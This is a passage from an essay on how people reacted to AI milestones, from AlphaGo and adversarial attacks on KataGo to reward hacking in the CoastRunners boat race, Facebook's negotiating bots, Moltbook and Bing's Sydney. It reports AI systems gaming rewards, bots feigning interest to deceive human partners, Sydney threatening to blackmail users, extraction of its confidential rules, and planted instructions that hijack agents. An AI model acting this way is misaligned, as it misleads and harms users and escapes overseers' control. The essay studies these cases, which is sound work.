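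The Chinese plan also called for laws and ethical rules on AI and for a system to supervise and evaluate its safety. These provisions were a small part of a document about growth, but they show that a government afraid of losing a race can also worry about the technology itself. That fear still affects whether competition or safety gets most of the money and deadlines.

The United States had explicitly considered extreme risks from AI in 2016, the year of the Lee match. That October, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described a "dystopian vision" of machines that humans could no longer understand or control. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", as quoted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute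 (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied such risks since the early 2000s. The officials reasoned that the right near-term policies would be almost the same whether or not these fears were justified, and that work on existing security and safety problems was the best preparation for later ones.

It would be unfair to judge the officials by what AI systems could do ten years later. In 2016 the world's most impressive AI program could only play a board game, and many informed people expected no dangerous general system for decades. The officials also showed some caution. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from a privacy organisation, quotes their demand that AI systems be "governable" and "open, transparent, and understandable". AlphaGo was the best-known system that was not understandable, though there is no evidence that its moves inspired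 the demand. The match clearly affected policy in South Korea, and probably in China, and it mostly led those governments to build more AI.

### Did Go stop counting as intelligence?

The shock did not last, and one popular explanation is the "AI effect". *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the habit of no longer calling a machine's solution to a problem AI once it has become commonplace. Before 2016, people often cited Go as a game that required human intuition. If they decided afterwards that it needed only a great deal of calculation, they would no longer see AlphaGo's victory as strong evidence of machine intelligence, and they would have less reason to fear it.

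Minocher describes several scholars who reinterpreted the victory this way, responding to DeepMind's publicity by calling AlphaGo a mathematical achievement or a narrow system. The same thing had happened to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Some of this was justified, because AlphaGo could only play Go, and pointing this out corrected *Nature*'s suggestion that such machines would become oracles.

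Among the general public, however, the AI effect explains less than it seems to. When Kelley and colleagues asked people in 2019 to describe AI, one Australian could think only of chess programs, so at least one person still counted chess as AI 22 years after Deep Blue. More importantly, if the AI effect held, concern would fade as people downgraded the achievement, but in South Korea concern about jobs apparently increased in the year after the match. The Korea Baduk Association gave AlphaGo an honorary rank and never treated Go as less of an intellectual feat.

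By July 2019, South Koreans were calm about AI. Kelley and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in eight countries, asking what feelings came to mind when they heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". This table shows the share of answers in each group for South Korea and four other rich countries.

| Feeling | South Korea | US, Canada, Australia and France |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 14% | 30–33% |
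| Useful | 19% | 7–11% |
| Futuristic | 38% | 19–22% |
| Exciting | 6% | 10–17% |

South Koreans, who had lived through the "AlphaGo shock", were thus about half as likely as people in the other countries to express worry unprompted. They often mentioned home automation and digital assistants, and Kelley and colleagues suggest that AI had become familiar to them as an everyday technology. That is habituation, which differs from the AI effect because people who are used to a machine can still regard it as intelligent.

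Nobody had asked the same question in the same countries before 2016, so Koreans may always have been less worried. They were also pessimistic about some effects of AI, with 61% expecting it to weaken personal relationships, the highest share in any of the eight countries. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that one dramatic encounter with an alien system leaves a population wary for years.

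A simpler explanation for the fading is that nothing bad happened. AlphaGo never cheated anyone or broke anything, and DeepMind retired it from competition in May 2017. Most people could not use it or encounter it in their own lives. People who dreaded it in March 2016 saw no further evidence of danger, so they could reasonably become calmer about Go programs. It is less clear that they should also have become calmer about AI in general, because Russell's and Krakovna's point about the speed of progress was as valid in 2019 as in 2016. No survey tracked the same people's opinions of Go and of AI from before the match to the years after it, so the AI effect remains a plausible but unmeasured contributor.

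### What the professionals learned

Professional Go players couldn't forget about the programs, because their careers depended on them. They studied the programs' alien moves closely for years, so their experience is better evidence about reliance than the polls are.

Go players were sceptical at first. In October 2015 an early version of AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and *Nature*'s editorial responded that intuitive machines "will need more than trust: they will demand faith". Minocher, who studied newsletters of the American Go Association and 837 discussions on an online Go forum, found that players did not accept this. Many thought Fan was too weak an opponent for the result to prove much, and expected Lee to win. Others asked what use the program would be to them, and whether it could ever explain why one move was better than another except by giving a chance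 of winning. Minocher argues that the community relied on evidence rather than faith, accepting AlphaGo's mastery only after it had beaten Lee and professionals had analysed the games at length.

DeepMind published its methods but did not release the program, so independent programmers built their own. From 2017, professionals could train with free programs such as Leela and its successor Leela Zero. These programs show the moves they rate best and the estimated chance of winning after each, but not the reasons. A player can test a puzzling suggestion by trying replies to it, but the program also evaluates those replies.

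Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, measured what this training did to the quality of play. They collected 25,033 professional games from 2015 to 2019 and had Leela Zero evaluate the first 30 moves of each game, some 750,000 decisions in all. For each player in each game they calculated *Y*, the average difference in winning chances between the player's moves and the moves Leela Zero preferred. It is zero for someone who always matches the program and negative for everyone else. They then estimated:

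*Y* = *α* + *β* · *Post* + *γ* + *δ*

*Post* is 1 for games played after the release of a superhuman version of Leela in February 2017 and 0 for earlier ones. *γ* and *δ* adjust for the player and the opponent. The estimate of *β* was 0.756. Before the release, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice, so the release closed about 30% of the gap. Players also made fewer serious errors, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller.

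To check whether something other than the programs had improved the players' game in those years, Choi and colleagues compared China and South Korea with Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. Chinese and Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japanese players used the programs too, so this comparison probably understates the effect. Players under 28 gained roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points more than older ones, which Choi and colleagues attribute to younger players being more open to the programs and better able to use them.

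However, the measure is flawed because it scores players by how closely they match a program that many of them were studying. Anyone who memorises the openings Leela Zero plays most often will score better, with or without any new understanding. Choi and colleagues partly answer this by showing that better scores were associated with more wins. But those wins came against human professionals playing in the usual human style, so they show that the players' trust in the programs was justified for beating such opponents.

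Their trust often went beyond this. Ke Jie called AlphaGo "the god of Go". When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, he explained that even if he became the best player in the world, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Choi and colleagues likewise write that even top professionals have no chance of beating such programs and that the programs' moves give the highest probability of winning. The programs' results made this a natural conclusion. Between the matches with Lee and Ke, for example, a version of AlphaGo won all 60 of its anonymous online games against professionals.

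### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo, a free program that the programmer David Wu released in 2019, learned by self-play and became one of the strongest of these systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, received a reward for winning, and could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

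An early version of the attacker won almost every game against KataGo when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into ending the game too soon under an unusually literal set of scoring rules, and Go players objected that this was a technicality. The researchers then found an attack that won under any normal rules. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo continues to evaluate the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the attacker captures the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo with enough search to be well above human strength.

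The attacker was poor at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. This breaks an assumption behind the ratings that made the programs look invincible. The Elo system, which ranks players of chess and Go, gives each a single number *R* and predicts how often player A will beat player B:

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

The attacker beat KataGo and KataGo beat every professional, but ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they give each player a single number. A player rated 1,000 points higher should win about 99.7% of the time, and anyone who usually beats KataGo should usually beat everyone KataGo beats. But a rating summarizes results only against the opponents a player has played, and KataGo had mostly played copies of itself and people trying to play well.

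A human could also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 online games against a bot based on KataGo, without computer help during play. He also beat Leela Zero this way, so the weakness was not limited to one program. A good amateur could probably have discovered it years earlier if anyone had thought to look.

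Experts already knew that Go programs had some unhuman faults, and developers worked on the ones they found. In the fourth game in Seoul, Lee played an unexpected move 78 and won, his only victory of the match. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that AlphaGo went wrong on its next move, but that its value network kept giving it about a 70% chance of winning until move 87. For several turns, its estimate of who was ahead was wrong. People mostly remembered the episode as a triumph for Lee. The London Review of Books (2016) notes that fans soon named move 78 the "Touch of God", and describes its interest for anyone curious about how human and artificial intelligence differ. Users of Leela Zero also knew that it could misread ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn to follow.

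But the strangeness of the programs' successful moves seems to have made players trust them more. When a professional could not understand a move by AlphaGo or Leela Zero, experience suggested that the program had seen further, and it usually had. Incomprehensible moves therefore looked deep, and they gave players no reason to ask whether the same program might overlook a threat that a human would notice.

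The people who did ask came from AI security research. They knew that slightly altered pictures could fool image classifiers, a kind of failure that Joe Carlsmith uses to illustrate alien concepts. In 2020 Gleave and colleagues had shown something similar for agents in simulated sports. A virtual runner that could normally get past a blocker often fell over when the blocker lay on the ground and twitched. Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo, a far stronger system, had the same problem. Their suspicion was justified, and it came from experiments like these rather than from how KataGo's play looked.

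The discovery changed little for players. They train with KataGo to beat other people, who seldom try to build a ring, so its advice is as useful for that purpose as before. The discovery matters more for systems that have to work when someone is trying to make them fail. An unbroken record against ordinary opponents is weak evidence that such a system is safe, however many games it covers.

KataGo's developers began to train it on positions from the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training a new attacker against each improved program.

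| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions taken from the attack | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training KataGo against attackers, each trained to beat its latest version | 81% |
| Replacing the type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design first used for images | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, so the problem would have seemed solved if researchers had tested only that attack. But most of the new attackers that won reliably used variations on the same ring. Go should be an easy setting for such defences, because the rules never change, the program is far stronger than any human, and the researchers can generate as many practice games as they can pay for.

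## The boat race and the Dota 2 bots: how AI researchers reacted to strange game play

The public mostly saw game-playing programs win, but AI researchers also watched them fail in training, often in ways no human player would. Any effect of visible strangeness on caution should therefore have been strongest among the researchers.

### The boat race

The best-known example comes from OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both later helped found Anthropic, describe training a reinforcement-learning agent on a video game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming that a high score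 would reflect a good race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could steer in a large circle and keep hitting the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

To see why this happens, suppose the course has 25 targets worth 100 points each, and a boat takes 100 seconds to finish, after which it can't score. Suppose also that a boat in the lagoon hits three such targets every 10 seconds.

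| Behaviour | Score in a 100-second game | Score in a 200-second game | Finishes the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the course | 2,500 | 2,500 | Yes |
| Circling in the lagoon | 3,000 | 6,000 | No |

An agent that maximises its score will circle. The designers could add a bonus of 1,000 points for finishing, which would make racing the better choice in the short game (3,500 against 3,000) but not in the long one (3,500 against 6,000). Even an enormous bonus might not work, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to reach the finish by accident before the bonus can affect it, whereas it will hit a target within seconds.

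*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 theory paper that opens with the boat race, examines how general the problem is. Let *S* be the score a behaviour can expect and *V* its value by the designers' real standard. The score is hackable if the agent has two possible behaviours, A and B, for which:

*S*(A) > *S*(B) but *V*(A) < *V*(B)

Circling and finishing are such a pair. The paper proves that if an agent can mix its behaviours in any proportion, a pair like this almost always exists. The only exceptions are scores that rank every behaviour exactly as the real standard does, and cases where *S* or *V* never changes. Designers can avoid this problem by limiting the agent to a finite list of behaviours, but then they have to know in advance which ones to allow.

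After observing the boat's behaviour, Clark and Amodei called it "harmless and amusing" in a game but warned that the same kind of mistake could be dangerous elsewhere. They suggested having agents imitate people, asking people to judge the agents' behaviour, or training agents on many games so that they learn what games usually reward. They explained that the last idea might fail because an agent that had learned from racing games that leaving the road carries little penalty might also leave it where doing so mattered.

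### Whether game agents prompted the safety research

Six months before the boat-race post, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already set out reward hacking as one of five research problems, and the post refers readers to that paper. The paper's main example was an imaginary robot that cleans offices. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, one rewarded for each mess it cleans up might make more of them, and one whose designers measure its work by how much bleach it uses might pour bleach down the drain.

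Games have a small part in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei and colleagues mention that agents had won video games by exploiting glitches, and that an agent could in principle run arbitrary computer code from inside Super Mario. Their most striking real case was older and came from circuit design. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, had to produce a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. They argued that such cases had turned up in so many fields that the problem was probably deep and general. Odd behaviour was therefore part of their evidence, though it came from scattered studies rather than one memorable event.

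"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed three trends that made accidents more pressing: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, including progress in Go and video games; more complex agents and environments; and more autonomy. It also said that systems which only make recommendations, "such as speech systems", usually have limited potential for harm. That was reasonable in 2016, but it directed attention away from the kind of harm that Cheng and colleagues later found in chatbots that flatter their users.

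A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried one of the remedies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written score with one that a neural network learns from people's choices. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The network gives every moment of a clip a predicted reward. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model assumes that the person will prefer the first with probability:

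e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

When two clips have the same total predicted reward, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 50%. When the first clip's total is one point higher, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent practises to get more of the predicted reward, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

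The method taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to write a formula for a good backflip. In the driving game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent learned faster than it would have from the game's own points.

Christiano and colleagues said they trained agents on human preferences because it is hard to write a reward for tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and a simple formula may produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. They cited *Concrete Problems* and two works on the dangers of advanced AI by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, but their reference list does not include the boat-race post. They used Atari games and simulated robots mainly because these environments take little compute to run and have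 known scores, so the researchers could check whether an agent trained on preferences did as well as one trained on the real reward. *Concrete Problems* had suggested Atari for a similar experiment before OpenAI published the boat race.

The researchers used the game agents mostly as convenient test beds, but the agents' odd behaviour occasionally changed the method. In one test on Pong, a simple tennis game, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, so the rallies repeated endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

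The next year, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues combined human preferences with demonstrations of good play in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In seven of nine games, their agents beat agents that only imitated people. They also reported cases in which an agent hacked the learned reward, so replacing the game's score with a model of human judgement had not removed the problem.

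Amodei co-wrote all four of these works, from *Concrete Problems* to the Atari study, and several of his colleagues contributed to more than one. This overlap is what one would expect if strange game play gave good examples to people who were already worried, and it is poor evidence that the examples persuaded anyone else.

Other researchers enjoyed the strangeness. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes requested on mailing lists for people who evolve computer programs and simulated creatures. It presents them chiefly as evidence that evolution is creative, although some involved hidden bugs in the researchers' code. A widely used catalogue led by Victoria Krakovna instead treats similar cases as designers' failures to specify what they wanted.

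The boat race is still the standard example of reward hacking. In his 2025 talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw said he could hardly begin without "this weird boat racing game", and added that people tend to know reward hacking when they see it. It is easier to recognise in a burning boat than in a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality, an example from the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The survey treats reward hacking as an everyday engineering problem and advises developers to record measures of the real task separately from the reward, which works whether or not the behaviour looks strange.

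### The Dota 2 match and Musk's warning

OpenAI's next well-known game agent learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight for control of a map. On 11 August 2017, at the game's world championship in Seattle, the bot beat former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 in a one-on-one version. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reports that the bot learned by playing against itself, without imitating people.

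The win was less clear-cut than it looked on stage. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* pointed out that several match conditions favoured the bot. OpenAI replied in effect that it had followed the standard rules for one-against-one games, but its engineers had chosen which item combinations the bot could buy and trained one opening manoeuvre separately.

According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), two days before the match a new version of the bot kept losing a lot of health in the first minutes of each game. The engineers considered going back to an older version until they noticed that the new one played superbly afterwards. It had learned to bait its opponents, which were copies of itself, into attacking rashly by appearing weak. A professional was due to arrive at four o'clock, so the engineers used the older version for the opening and the new one for the rest, and finished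 with twenty minutes to spare. More self-play later trained the bot to resist this tactic.

A machine that pretends to be weak sounds like something Seth Herd thinks would alarm people, but the engineers treated it as a fault to fix before an appointment. That was sensible in a game, where bluffing is part of playing well.

They were also open about the bot's weaknesses. At the championship they let players try to beat it by any means, and the players found three reliable methods in over 1,000 games. In one, a player lured dozens of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map while the bot slowly lost its defensive tower. Like KataGo, the bot could fail in situations self-play had not covered, but its developers looked for the failures within days. They concluded that the five-player version would have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations", and advertised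 for engineers to build it.

On the night of the match, Elon Musk, a co-founder and funder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the game was far more complex than chess or Go. TechSpot's *OpenAI's bot beats some of the world's greatest DOTA 2 players* reports that he then warned that anyone not concerned about AI safety should be, because AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". The United States and North Korea were exchanging nuclear threats that month. CNN (2017) repeated the comparison and called the victory "possibly a cautionary" story.

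Musk had been warning about AI for years, so the match can't have caused his concern, but it gave him an occasion and an audience. It was also weak support for his warning, since a bot's wins in one-against-one games are very little evidence about whether AI is more dangerous than a nuclear-armed state. No government is known to have acted on the warning, and neither of OpenAI's two posts about the match mentions any danger from AI. Musk's comparison got into the news, but in making it he named no particular fault and asked for no particular precaution, so there was little for anyone to act on.

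### Yudkowsky on the missing fire alarm

Two months later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no visible event would ever settle the matter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time.

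Yudkowsky concluded that people hesitate more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. Smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving the building becomes socially acceptable. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but never a shared signal that would make it socially acceptable to act on them.

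One reason was that an impressive feat can always mean that the task was easier than people thought. Yudkowsky believed this was mostly true of Deep Blue and chess. But he took AlphaGo as a sign that fairly general methods went further than he had expected, though he admitted that nobody could prove it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how far reasonable people can differ after watching the same match. Suppose two people each think there is a 10% chance that AGI is close. One of them considers AlphaGo's victory four times as likely if AGI is close as if it is far off, and moves to about 31%. The other considers it equally likely either way and stays at 10%, and the match alone can't settle which of them is right.

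Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would recognise the signs. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers, one of which was a robot emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything.

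Yudkowsky's second essay, MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), came out a week later. AlphaGo Zero, the newest version of DeepMind's Go program, had learned without any human games and passed the best humans after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky had long argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI would improve suddenly. Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and with a simpler design from a single laboratory. He granted that Go is a closed system and that the program was nowhere near general. Hanson answered that one capable program built around one simple tool is weak evidence of how complex a broadly capable system has to be.

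Their disagreement is a small example of what the fire-alarm essay describes. Yudkowsky, who was about as worried as anyone, cared about AlphaGo Zero's speed and simplicity, which a viewer could not have learned from watching the board. He did not discuss whether its moves looked strange.

There are good objections to the fire-alarm argument. One reader replied that people respond to alarms because they have practised since childhood, so researchers could choose a sign in advance and train themselves to act on it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought certain achievements could serve as warnings, like canaries in a coal mine. A critic in the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* answered that this works only if enough time remains after the canaries collapse. The argument is also hard to refute, because Yudkowsky allowed that a general panic might happen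 but said in advance it would be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a film.

He was more convincing when he said that people need not wait for an alarm. He cited *Concrete Problems* as evidence that useful work was already possible, and that work had indeed begun without one. However, he assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. A later reader asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted as one. In the original discussion, another reader had guessed that public attitudes might change when talking home robots arrived and people found them uncanny.

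### The search for computing power

The game results also encouraged OpenAI to expand its research. Jakub Pachocki (2026), who worked on the Dota 2 bots and is now the company's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that around 2017 projects in self-play, robotics and language modelling kept improving as OpenAI gave them more computing power. He says this led the company to seek far more computing power than it had planned and to concentrate on a few methods that could use it.

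This is a recollection from nine years later, but documents from the time support it. Five days after the Dota 2 match, OpenAI wrote that self-play could take a system from far below human level to superhuman "given sufficient compute". The idea was older than the match. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and at the start of March that year the Dota 2 agent was still learning a single skill in a simplified setting. The bots' rapid improvement over the summer can only have strengthened a belief that some people at OpenAI already held.

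The next system, a five-player bot called OpenAI Five, trained on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores and played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself every day, according to OpenAI's 2018 announcement. In April 2019 it became the first AI system to defeat the reigning world champions of an esport, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019).

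Musk also wanted the money raised. According to OpenAI's 2024 timeline, he agreed in the summer of 2017, around the time of his North Korea warning, that OpenAI should create a for-profit company. OpenAI published this while he was suing it, so it had reason to choose its facts carefully, but it also released some of his emails. In a later one, he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business*, 2024).

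Musk's warning and his demand for money were compatible if he believed that careful people had to build powerful AI before careless ones did. Pachocki similarly says that OpenAI decided to scale up because it could influence the effects of AGI only if it stayed at the frontier. In retrospect, he considers the language project the most important of the three because it led to the GPT models. He also says that learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues had tested on Atari games and a backflipping robot, was key to training the first AI assistants.

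## Two chatbots that turned strange: Facebook's negotiators in 2017 and Bing's Sydney in 2023

In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained chatbots by trial and error, as OpenAI had trained its game agents, and some of the chatbots stopped producing readable English. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote fluent English but told one user that it loved him and another that it could ruin him. Both episodes made headlines around the world, though neither system could do much harm.

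### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal*, set out to build chatbots that could bargain. Two negotiators see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree on how to divide them. Each has a private list of what the items are worth to it, and the full set is worth ten points. Each scores the value of the items it gets, or zero if they reach no agreement.

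The researchers paid people to hold 5,808 of these negotiations by text and trained a small language model to imitate them. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then had the model practise against another copy, with the points as its reward. After each dialogue, training gave every word the agent had used a credit of:

*γ*^(*T* − *t*) · (*r* − *μ*)

Here *r* is the agent's score in this dialogue, *μ* is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the dialogue and *t* is the position of the word. The factor *γ*, set at 0.95, gives later words more of the credit. If an agent averages 5 points and scores 8 this time, its last word gets a credit of 3 and a word ten places earlier gets 1.8. Training makes words with positive credit more likely in similar situations and words with negative credit less likely.

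This formula doesn't reward good English. An agent paired with a fixed model trained on human dialogues still has to use words that the model responds to sensibly. But when Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn, each could adjust to the other's odd usage, and they drifted away from human language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) printed an exchange in which one bot wrote "i i can i i i everything else" and the other replied that balls "have a ball to me to me to me", repeating the last two words several more times.

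It is unclear how much of the bots' garbled language meant anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared it to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, while The Register considered it barely language. The paper mentions the drift only in passing and reports no test of whether the phrases had stable meanings. Either way, the drift was a mild form of reward hacking, since Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people.

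As a remedy, the researchers kept one agent unchanged while the other learned, and after every four rounds of trial and error they gave the learner a round of ordinary training on the human dialogues. They also had it plan ahead by drafting ten messages, simulating five continuations of each and sending the message with the best average result. Against human partners, the strongest version averaged 4.6 points to their 4.2, although 43% of its negotiations ended without a deal.

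This repaired, readable version sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to it, so that it could later "concede" the item in return for something valuable. That behavior is more relevant to safety than what the garbled version did. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The human partners had been told they were bargaining with other people, and few seemed to notice that they weren't.

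### How a routine adjustment became an emergency

Facebook announced the research on 14 June 2017. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, a design magazine described the odd dialogues a month later without alarm. The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened human civilisation, and by the end of July many people had merged the two stories.

Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) traces how the story spread in India. Most outlets took it from a news agency that cited the website Tech Times, which had linked to another website, Inquisitr. Outside India, the Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented a language, and an Australian television channel called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (McKay, 2017)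 corrected the story as early as 31 July, but it continued to spread.

Lewis told Snopes there had been "no panic" and that the project was still running. His team had stopped some experiments and changed the reward, which is a normal part of such research. The paper Facebook released in June, weeks before the headlines appeared, already described the fix.

People were alarmed, although these programs could only exchange messages about hats and balls. Most headlines were about the secret language, though The Independent did mention the bots' feigned interest in worthless items. The feigned interest deserved more attention, because a bot that misleads people in plain English, without their noticing that it is a bot, is closer to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers than one that can only exchange gibberish with a copy of itself.

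Some of the concern behind the panic was reasonable, because people can't supervise agents whose messages they can't read. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that private codes were a "very general phenomenon" among agents trained together. He thought them harmless because the tasks were so limited, but that reasoning doesn't apply to agents with broader tasks. Lewis offered the reassurance that AI systems always pursue goals that people have given them, but OpenAI's burning boat was also pursuing the goal its designers had given it.

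### The secret language returns

The story has come back at least twice. In February 2025 two developers at a London hackathon, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, showed two AI voice assistants discussing a hotel booking by telephone. When the assistants detected that both were machines, they switched from speech to electronic chirps. The developers used voice software from ElevenLabs, whose *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes how a video of the demonstration went viral.

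In answers reproduced in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Starkov explained that he and Pidkuiko had told each assistant to switch to chirps if the other was an AI and agreed. The assistants had not invented the chirps, which came from an existing free program, and dial-up modems had used similar methods since the 1980s. The developers wanted to save the cost of generating speech that no human needed to hear. Anyone with the same program could decode the messages.

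Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, caused more alarm in early 2026. Some posts called for encrypted channels that humans couldn't read, and Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI development escapes human control. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares these reactions with the Facebook story and explains why the causes differed. In 2017 the code emerged because it helped the bots score points. The agents on Moltbook were finished language models that were no longer learning from what they did. Their training data included plenty of science fiction and human requests for a private chat, and probably also the press coverage of Facebook's bots.

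Many of the most alarming posts were not written by agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites an investigation that found a security hole that let people post as any agent on the site. Business Today (2026) reports that a human pretending to be a bot wrote a post asking for private spaces, which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy had shared. Harlan Stewart of MIRI examined three viral screenshots about secret communication. He traced two to people marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. MIRI warns of extinction from AI, so Stewart had no obvious motive to play the story down.

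Moltbook did have serious faults, but they were less eerie. Kahn reports that a security firm found an unprotected database containing 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages. In another analysis, 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them. Many of the agents could act on their owners' computers, so an agent that was only imitating a plot or obeying a planted instruction could still delete files. Batra, who now runs a company that makes AI agents, said he would not install the software behind these agents on any personal device.

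Some current methods do make communication between agents harder to follow. BBC Science Focus' *The world’s first AI-only social media is seriously weird* describes DroidSpeak, which lets agents built on the same model pass each other their internal working memory instead of text. Engineers designed it for speed, not secrecy, but a person checking what one agent told another has no words to read. Computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn warns in the article that such communication will make it hard for people and agents to work as a team.

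### Sydney's threats and declarations of love

Microsoft released its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. Within days, some of them had encountered a persona that used the name Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename for the project.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, persuaded the chatbot to reveal what looked like its confidential rules and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then the messages disappeared from his screen. It also claimed, without evidence, to have spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams.

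*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* recounts Sydney's most famous conversation, a two-hour exchange with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Sydney described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, declared that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Roose compared Sydney to a moody teenager trapped in a second-rate search engine.

Sydney was strange in a different way from the Facebook bots or AlphaGo's move 37. Jealousy and resentment are familiar human emotions, and people were disturbed to find them in a search engine. This fits Seth Herd's prediction that people will recoil from machines that seem half human. It fits Kovařík's argument less well, because people saw another recognisably human character behind the polite assistant.

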